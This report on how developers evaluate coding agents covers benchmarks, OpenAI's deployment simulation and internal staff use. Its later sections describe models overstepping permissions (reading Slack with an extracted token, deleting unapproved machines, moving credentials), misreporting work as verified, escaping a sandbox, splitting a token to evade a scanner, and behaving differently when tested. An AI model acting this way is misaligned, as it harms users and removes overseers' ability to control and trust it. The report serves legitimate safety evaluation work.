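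Scores at launch in June 2026 were low. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. On all 150 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%. Each score is an average over five runs at the model's best reasoning setting, so it may be higher than a user would get with the default settings.

Some of the difficulty comes from strict standards. One task requires every warning in a program to go through a new function. Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line of a multi-line warning through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same output, but the warning would be split if someone later changed where the function sends its text. The maintainer made this a blocker, though another might have let it pass, given how often METR's reviewers rejected code that their own projects had accepted.

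Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-bench Pro, but they apply the figure to wrong solutions that the grader accepts in one place and to all grading errors in another. Outsiders cannot check either claim, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models don't train on them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its FrontierCode results from Cognition. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Devin, Cognition's own coding agent, among the harnesses used, so Cognition both runs the benchmark and competes on it. Version 1.1 gives a zero to runs flagged for looking up solutions online. Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

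### Private tests

A developer can keep its own test tasks out of training data and base them on work it understands well. When OpenAI launched codex-1 in May 2025, it reported the model's results on SWE-bench Verified and on a set of real software tasks from inside the company. It left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because they would not run on its systems. It tested the model at the reasoning setting that customers would get, which is the right choice for a release decision. But outsiders can't inspect the internal tasks, and one AI company's code may not resemble that of a bank or a small web shop. OpenAI also worked with outside testers, including Cisco, to see how Codex performed on different codebases. It still told users to check all the agent's code by hand.

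Customers have private tests too. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and InfoQ (2026) lists its scores on two public tests as 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1. OpenAI's launch page also quotes the trading firm Jane Street as saying that the model had achieved the best results on the firm's internal coding benchmarks. Such results are useful evidence because the developer did not write the tests, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

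Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evaluations recommends that teams building their own test set start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, such as those in a bug tracker. Two experts should independently agree on whether an attempt passes, and a known working solution should pass every grader. If a strong model fails a task on all of 100 attempts, the task is usually flawed. The set should also include cases where the agent should not do what is being tested. For example, Anthropic's web search tests included questions that the model should answer without searching, because otherwise a model that searched for everything would have scored well.

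Private tests can also leak answers. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history from its earlier attempts. Anthropic recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment. It also does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

### Tests of new ability and regression tests

Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what an agent can newly do, from regression tests, which check that it can still do what it did before. Capability scores should start low, to leave room for improvement, while regression scores should stay close to 100%, since a drop suggests that something has broken. Once an agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task to the regression set. For example, fixing a login bug might begin as a hard task and later become a check that every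 new version must pass.

A score of 40% is therefore a good starting point for an ability test but a serious failure on a regression test. An ability test can no longer measure progress when scores are near 100%, and it can miss progress if it tests the wrong kind of work. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt tests missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks.

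The release threshold for regression tests also needs to allow for chance failures. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of 200 independent regression tasks 99% of the time. It would fail two tasks per run on average and pass all 200 in only about 13% of runs (0.99^200). A team that blocked a release for any failure would usually reject the agent even if it hadn't changed. Rerunning the failed tasks several times helps distinguish a real regression from bad luck.

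Engineers also keep informal sets of hard problems. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says he gives every new model the same personal tests and that Fable, one of Anthropic's models, was the first to pass them all. But when Fable struggled, he had it direct a group of smaller agents, so the result also depended on the harness. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the finance company Ramp, gave Fable two long-standing problems in the company's code and says it made a lot of progress on both. He wants staff to keep the problems that a model can't yet solve and try them on the next release.

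Test sets that engineers keep themselves can reveal new abilities early, and those engineers know what a good answer looks like. But the sets contain few tasks, and the person judging the result usually knows which model produced it, so they are better for deciding what to investigate than for approving a release.

### "It beats the last model on our tests, so ship it"

Launch announcements often compare a new model with the one before it. The argument for release that such comparisons suggest has five premises:

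1. The new model scores higher than the old one on our tests.
2. A higher score means that the model does those tasks better.
3. The tasks resemble the work that users will bring.
4. A model that is better on average is no worse at anything important.
5. The old model was good enough to release.

A small benchmark lead may be due to chance. Suppose one model solves 70 of 100 tasks and another solves 76, with one attempt at each. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, roughly the same as the lead. Repeating the attempts and comparing the models task by task makes the estimate more precise. Anthropic accepts small test sets early in development, when changes have large effects, but says that a mature agent may need larger and harder ones.

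A real lead may still not mean better work, as OpenAI's audits showed. Comparisons can be more reliable than absolute scores, because a faulty test that rejects correct answers penalises both models, and the ranking can still be correct when each score is misleading. Exposure to the answers can distort the ranking, though, because a newer model may have trained on more recent data that includes them. Some models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

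Showing that tests match real work is harder. In METR's study, GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which automated tests don't measure. A company that ranked models by test results alone could choose the one whose code its reviewers like less. Internal tasks help if users' work resembles the developer's own, and customers' tests help show whether it does.

An average can also hide losses. The model that solved 76 tasks instead of 70 might have solved ten new ones and failed four that the old model could do, making the product worse for anyone who relied on it for those four. Regression tests catch such losses only in the abilities they cover, and developers have released changes that passed their tests but still made a product worse.

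The old model is a poor standard if it was bad at something important. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the released product, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that went beyond its targets in 40% of cases would also have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol, but few people would call it safe. The 0% result is also weak evidence if the test had few cases.

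The argument is reasonable when the new model replaces one that proved acceptable in practice, for the same users and the same kind of work. It is much weaker when the new model will reach a wider public or work with less supervision, because the old model's record provides little evidence about those conditions.

### Readiness checklists

Several authors have published lists of what a team should have in place before it deploys an agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), by two academics in Singapore and an IBM researcher, sets out ten questions for organisations that want to use agents. Five apply before deployment. They cover recording full transcripts, identifying the most likely failures in the team's field, setting measurable acceptance criteria, testing the whole workflow in a copy of the real environment, and arranging human oversight and a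 way to undo changes. The other five cover monitoring, user reports, correcting failed runs, learning from them and reporting how thorough the testing was.

Huo and colleagues do not set a pass mark, and they say there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. They cite research on open-source agent projects that found only about 7% to 8% of tests covered matters such as security, speed and recovery from faults. Despite their paper's title, they accept that well-tested agents still fail in use.

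Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, reduces readiness to one number. He works for ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the evaluation tool that calculates it. The ProofAgent Index rates an agent from 0 to 100 on its behaviour in tests (E), the quality of its instructions and other context (Q), its compliance with rules (C) and the organisation's control over it (G). With equal weights, the starting score is

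index = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

The score is a geometric mean, which penalises one weak rating more than an ordinary average does. An agent with ratings of 95, 90, 90 and 30 would score 69 rather than 76. Because 69 may still look acceptable, Bousetouane caps the score below the level needed for approval if there is a hard block, such as a critical safety failure or missing compulsory evidence.

| Source | Author's interest | What the team produces | What stops a release |
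|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | Academic and industrial research | Answers to ten questions | Criteria that the team sets itself |
| Bousetouane | Works for the company that makes the tool | One score and a readiness band | A hard block, missing evidence or a low score |
| Anthropic | Sells models and a coding agent | A maintained set of tasks and graders | Left to the team |

The hard block is the most useful part of Bousetouane's index, and a team can adopt it without buying or installing anything. It treats safety as a limit instead of averaging it into a score, as Rabanser and colleagues advise. The evidence for the score itself is weaker. Bousetouane checks whether agents with lower scores fail more often on test cases held back from the scoring, but those cases come from the same ProofAgent tool. This check can show that the index predicts results on the company's own tests,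 but not that high-scoring agents will fail less often with real customers.

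## Forecasting behaviour by replaying past work

A developer that writes its own test tasks has to guess what users will ask for. OpenAI also has a large record of what users have already asked for, and in June 2026 it published a method, called deployment simulation, that replays past user sessions with an unreleased model to forecast how that model will behave in use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe three weaknesses in ordinary safety tests. The tests cover only the faults that someone thought to look for. Developers often pick test prompts because they cause trouble, so the failure rate in testing reveals little about the rate in normal use. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

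### From old sessions to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent sessions with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer was not yet tracking.
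4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading method for each, and counts how often each one occurs. If 20 in 100,000 replies claim work that the model never did, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the developer applies the same graders to the new model's real replies and compares the rates with the forecast.

The fifth step distinguishes the method from most release tests because it can show that the developer was wrong. The main simplification is in the second step, where the candidate writes only one reply per session. A replay therefore can't show how the user would have reacted or how a mistake would have grown over several exchanges. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they replayed several turns.

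### How close the forecasts came

The main study covered ChatGPT, not Codex. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and left out employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers and any conversation with an attached file.

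They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some involve harmful content, such as hate speech, while others involve dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task, which matters just as much in a coding agent. A version of GPT-5 graded every reply. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but revised them after the model's release because they had improved the method. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

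To score a forecast, they mostly used the symmetric multiplicative error:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

The forecast error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. For hate speech, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 39.0, an error of about 1.6. A forecast of about 61 would have scored the same. The formula doesn't work when a rate is zero, so the researchers add half a case to every count. A fault that never appears in 200,000 replays therefore gets a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

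In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 10,000, but often not to detect a one-third increase in a fault's rate.

A release decision may depend only on whether misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Those prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of them, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts in 7.

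The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* opens by giving 92% as the success rate for predicting error trends, but that figure comes from 13 cases. The challenging prompts got six of these wrong. Three of the six were on extremism, where the prompts had drawn no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation predicts the direction correctly in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation is right 20 times and the prompts 16. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but by a smaller margin than the headline figures suggest.

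The assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one was a harder baseline to beat. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast | Error of "same as before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
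| Hate speech | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast a sharp fall in calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, but the rate tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

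Their main statistical test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count:

score = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of faulty replies among N. Lower scores are better. The simulation beat "same as before" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse because its misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success in forecasting lies about tools. Its average had initially been slightly better, but the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and they published the correction.

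The simulation did better where behaviour changed, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change, which limits how useful this is.

To find where the errors came from, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would have reproduced the real rates, but for the worst categories the replayed rates were far off. Switching from GPT-5.4's conversations to GPT-5.2's made less difference, and with a perfect replay the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The worst errors therefore came mainly from the replay's imperfect copy of the product, not from the age of the conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect that their replay software differed from the software that runs ChatGPT, and say they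 have since fixed this.

### New faults and rare ones

The audit in the third step has found one real problem, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have exposed it before release, but they ran the audit afterwards, when OpenAI already knew about the problem. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so this one success shows little about whether the audit would catch a rarer fault.

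For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misconduct would occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit detects any fault that appears at least ten times.

OpenAI does not expect these experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but for now they leave the rarest and worst failures to targeted tests.

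### Evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. This matters to a release decision because a model that behaves well only when it expects to be graded will look safer before release than after.

In one of several measurements by Williams and colleagues, a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 read a complete session and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT sessions as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed sessions, 100% of SWE-bench sessions and at least 98.9% of sessions from each of the other conventional tests. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Some of the real sessions it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

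The researchers also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of sessions, compared with 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in replays. Replays are much closer to real use than ordinary tests are. But this evidence comes from chat, where a replay only has to supply text, while a coding replay must also provide a computer for the model to work on.

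### Replaying a coding session

Suppose a programmer asked a coding agent to fix a login bug last month, and a developer wants to know how a new model would have handled the request. The original session may have involved hundreds of tool calls, and the new model will make different ones. It might read a file, run the tests, or query a cloud service whose data has changed since then. Recreating the exact state of all those systems is often impossible. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

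OpenAI's answer is a second language model that plays the part of the tools. When the candidate requests a command, this tool simulator supplies the result. On its own it was unconvincing, so OpenAI gave it four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical request gets the identical answer, including any error messages
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator can run commands
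- a database of past tool requests and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

In the login example, the simulator could actually run the tests in the container. If the candidate tried to put its fix on the live website, the simulator would have to invent a plausible reply, and the website would not change.

To score realism, OpenAI shows a language model judge the same opening of a session with two endings, one real and one replayed, and asks it to pick the real one. If it picks the replay 50% of the time, it can't tell them apart. On about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a judge based on GPT-5.4 picked the replay 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them.

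OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol picked that model's replays as real 42% of the time, down from 49.5% in earlier results. The drop may reflect a better judge rather than a worse simulator. A judge can also notice that a different model wrote the ending, which isn't evidence of how well the tools were simulated. Either way, the judge was right 58% of the time, so it could still detect some difference between the replays and real work.

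### Severity levels and the coding results

OpenAI's monitor, an automated grader, gives each replayed coding task a severity level from 0 to 4. Low-severity misconduct includes overstating confidence or success. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, disabling a monitoring system or uploading passwords to an unapproved service. OpenAI reserves severity 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and says that no real behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra has reached it.

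In its June tests, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue the same internal sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often, though still rarely. OpenAI suspects this was partly because the model is more persistent, especially at the highest reasoning settings. Monitoring of real internal use showed a rise of similar size, which gives the simulated result some support.

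GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal Codex tasks:

| Result on the same 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sessions whose reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

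The fall from 73 to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally prone to severe flags, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. Astra still drew about one severe flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company that gave it 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six a day. Finding no severity-4 flags in this many tasks only rules out rates above about 1 in 18,000, assuming that the monitor would recognise such behaviour.

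The flagged replays show agents exceeding their authority to get a job done. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without the user's authorisation. In another, a safeguard allowed only code from the main branch to go live. Astra changed the deployment script to exempt the unreviewed code that the user wanted to deploy. A test that checked only whether the job got done could have passed both. Despite the overall improvement, Astra also searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

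Astra's evaluation awareness is a bigger reason for doubt. Its reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the comparison would make its behaviour look better than it is in real use. OpenAI therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This excludes tasks where Astra wrote down its suspicion, but not tasks where it suspected a test and left that out of its reasoning. OpenAI puts more weight on the realism score, which was 42.6%, almost the same as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But that score measures whether GPT-5.6 Sol can spot a replay, and Astra may be better at it.

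Astra's awareness was even higher in conventional safety tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The replays are better evidence than Apollo's tests, but weaker than the ChatGPT results, where replays and real use produced similar levels of awareness.

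OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* followed in November 2026. In passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the two GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving agents. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, so a coding agent built on them could fail without telling the user. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he argues that similar scores mean the models have regressed. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, because a model that behaves equally well and one that is better at spotting tests could produce the same results.

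### Old requests and the wrong users

Every replay starts from a request that a user made to an older model. When a new model can do more, people give it longer jobs and connect it to more systems, and the record contains none of those requests. Old conversations had little effect in the ChatGPT study, but that is reassuring only for modest upgrades. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. Using the most recent sessions may help, but they would still lack these new kinds of request.

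The coding forecasts also relied entirely on sessions from OpenAI's staff, whose use of an agent is a poor guide to the public's. Both the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards describe the results mainly as a signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety for outside users. For Astra, OpenAI also used only tasks whose conversation and workspace it could reconstruct. This may under-represent tasks that depended heavily on outside systems, which are the tasks where an agent can do the most harm.

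Comparing two models in the same simulator removes errors that affect both equally, so OpenAI trusts the relative change more than the rate itself. But a relative forecast is harder to check against real use. OpenAI also changed its simulation method so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly compare its published forecasts for that model with what happened. A developer that keeps improving its method will face the same problem unless it also keeps the old version running.

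### Models that grade models

These studies are so large that language models do nearly all the grading. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than others. OpenAI also looks for changes between models without adjusting for the number of categories it tests, so at its chosen threshold, a check of 20 categories could produce about two apparent changes by chance.

For coding agents, the grader relies heavily on the chain of thought, because the same action can be an honest mistake or a deliberate deception. This weakens the Astra comparison, because OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could reflect misconduct that became harder to see. The effect is probably smaller for severity 3, since deleting data or disabling a safeguard leaves evidence in the commands. It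 could be larger for low-severity flags, many of which concern honesty. Human review of a random sample of unflagged replays would help show how much the grader misses, although reviewers would also struggle to recognise deception from actions alone.

### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so they can't repeat these forecasts. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

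Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error on the misconduct categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An independent group could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly which faults are common in a chat model and to compare models from different companies on the same conversations.

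WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because its conversations came from ChatGPT. It also contains no coding-agent sessions with files, tools and a recoverable workspace. Williams and colleagues say that public data for agents would need separate validation. Such data would be harder to collect, since real coding sessions usually contain private code. For now, the public largely has to trust OpenAI's coding forecasts.

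## Use inside the company before release

Replaying old sessions can forecast how a model will behave, but not whether people would choose to use it. To find that out, a company can give the agent to its own staff for real work and see whether they keep using it voluntarily over several weeks, on large, messy codebases and for tasks that nobody would have thought to put in a test.

### How Claude Code spread through Anthropic

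Claude Code began as one of several experiments Cherny ran after he joined Anthropic. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview with him and the product manager Cat Wu, he says he first ran Claude in his terminal for odd jobs such as commenting on the music he was playing. Then he let it run commands and write code, and he was soon using it every day. The core team got access next, and he was surprised that they also began using it daily. Anthropic then opened it to all its engineers and researchers, and Cherny recalls the chart of daily internal users rising almost vertically for days. He concluded that people outside the company should be able to try it too.

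Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also surprised. Cherny told Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Amodei had asked him, "Hey, are you forcing engineers to use this? Why is everyone using it?" Forced use would have been weak evidence that the tool was good. Two details support Cherny's account that it spread voluntarily. Anthropic's staff also had rival coding tools, and Cherny built his early experiments on the same public interface that customers used, so at that stage his colleagues weren't drawn by a private model.

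Anthropic also used the chart to help decide how much to invest. Cherny says the company puts as few people as it can on a new product and wanted signs of demand before adding more. Wu joined the team after using the tool for data analysis and sending Cherny a lot of feedback.

The makers told this story after the product had succeeded, and a podcast would be unlikely to cover a tool that staff loved but the public ignored. They also gave no numbers for the chart. In a count of daily users, someone who merges ten good changes counts the same as someone who tries the tool once and discards the result, though the second person would probably stop using it within a few weeks.

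### OpenAI's figures for its own engineers

OpenAI opened the cloud version of Codex as a research preview in May 2025, without waiting for most of its staff to adopt it first. According to OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025), just over half of its engineers were using Codex in July, and nearly all were by 6 October, when the company declared the product generally available. OpenAI also reports that they merge 70% more pull requests each week.

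The 70% gain is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say what it is comparing. It could be the same engineers before and after they took up Codex, or users and non-users. Much of the rise in use may come from a better model, since OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September, or from a growing expectation that everyone would use the company's own product. Pull requests vary in size, and an agent makes small ones easy to produce. Codex automatically reviews almost every pull request at OpenAI, so some of the gain may come from faster review, and Codex is often checking code it wrote. The share of merged changes that engineers later had to undo or repair would be a better measure of quality, but the announcement doesn't give it.

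Wu says Anthropic is trying to measure more rigorously the time between an engineer's first saved change and the merge, and the number of features that engineers wouldn't otherwise have built. She gives the example of a support worker who reports a bug and gets a fix ten minutes later from an engineer who would have left the bug in the backlog without Claude Code. The second measure comes closer to showing that the tool is worth using, but it relies on engineers guessing what they would have done without it.

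Adoption also stops being informative once nearly everyone uses the tool, because a better version can't raise it and a slightly worse one may not lower it. After that, the model staff pick when they have several is a more useful measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that many employees have made GPT-6.2 Sol their default, but it gives no number, so outsiders can't compare that with earlier models.

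### "Our engineers love it, so it is ready"

Staff use is more useful for ruling out a release than for approving one. If staff stop using an agent after two weeks, even though they get it free, understand it well and work near the people who built it, customers will probably stop too, unless the product is meant for beginners. If staff like the agent, they may find it worth using only because of these advantages.

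The break-even formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks that would take an hour by hand. An engineer at the company spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt and 20 cleaning up each failure, so the agent saves 13 minutes per task on average. A customer who needs 30 minutes to review and 40 to clean up loses 10 minutes per task with the same agent. In this invented example, staff would honestly say in a survey that they like the agent.

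Some of these differences are easier to correct than others.

| How staff differ from customers | Effect on the evidence | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| They are expert and know the model's limits | They choose suitable tasks and catch errors quickly | Report results separately for new hires and people outside engineering |
| The makers help them | Problems disappear before anyone counts them | Offer only the public documentation, and log each request for help |
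| They pay nothing | They use the agent on jobs that aren't worth the price | Give teams a budget at customer prices |
| They may run another build or other settings | They test something that customers won't get | Have part of the staff use the exact public version with its defaults |
| They aren't trying to cause harm | Misuse hardly appears | None within normal staff use; it needs dedicated attackers |

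The difference in price is the simplest to fix. At the time of the interview, Claude Code cost outside users about $6 per day of use, or $120 over 20 working days, while Latent Space put the rival editor Cursor at $20 a month. Anthropic's staff paid nothing, and some reportedly ran up more than $1,000 in a day. Cherny argues that the cost is small next to an engineer's salary if the tool makes the engineer 50% to 70% more productive. To test that claim, Anthropic would need a team that spends its own budget rather than staff with unlimited free use.

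A company can also fix a difference between the build its staff use and the one customers get, but it has to notice the difference first, as the mismatch of April 2026 showed. Differences in settings can instead make a model look worse to staff than to customers. OpenAI's staff widely use the highest reasoning settings, where GPT-5.6 Sol is especially persistent, so they may see more overreach than customers on the default setting.

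The effect of staff expertise is much harder to remove. Even a new recruit at an AI company is an unusual programmer, and Cherny describes Claude Code as a tool "for power users". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the work is unusual too. So staff adoption is good evidence that an agent is worth using for people like the staff, and a fair reason to let some outsiders try it, which is all Cherny concluded from his chart. Showing that it is ready for everyone requires evidence from other kinds of user.

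### Accidents during internal use

Giving an agent to staff is itself a release, because employees connect it to real systems and often have broader access than a customer would. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's staff can let internally deployed models reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's own infrastructure.

The GPT-5.6 system card describes three incidents from internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, as summarised by OpenAI's automated monitor. In the first, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software) by name. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

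In the second, the model changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the monitor, the model knew this was false. When challenged, the model found that the script had been given the expected answer. In the third, a remote job couldn't read its cloud files. The model searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not allowed it to move credentials between machines.

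OpenAI picked these examples and doesn't say how many similar cases there were, so they can't show how often such problems occur, as the replays of past sessions can. In the first two, the user noticed something was wrong and pushed back. A customer who knew less about the project might have accepted the verified equation. OpenAI justified the launch by saying that such behaviour was rare, and it advised users to supervise the model, particularly on long jobs.

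Agents can also misread ordinary instructions. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. To write a test for this, someone would have had to anticipate the misreading.

Harm from internal use can also reach people who never agreed to take part. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares such harm to an aircraft on a test flight crashing onto people who weren't passengers. The article also warns that a malicious insider could exploit versions that lack the public product's safeguards, and that a model used to write research code could quietly distort the experiments behind its successor. These last two risks are hypothetical, but OpenAI's July disclosures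 included actual harm to an outside company.

### OpenAI's pause and restart

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused and later restored internal use of an unreleased model. The model, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture that spring, was built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

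In one internal test, an OpenAI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opened the pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

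In the other example, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a code that grants access to a system. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner couldn't detect the whole token. It said openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look harmless to a safeguard that checked one action at a time.

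OpenAI responded in four ways:

- It wrote new tests based on the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs, which it had been worse at.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and that everything they missed was of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it ran a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on the machine, and only a timeout prevented the damage.

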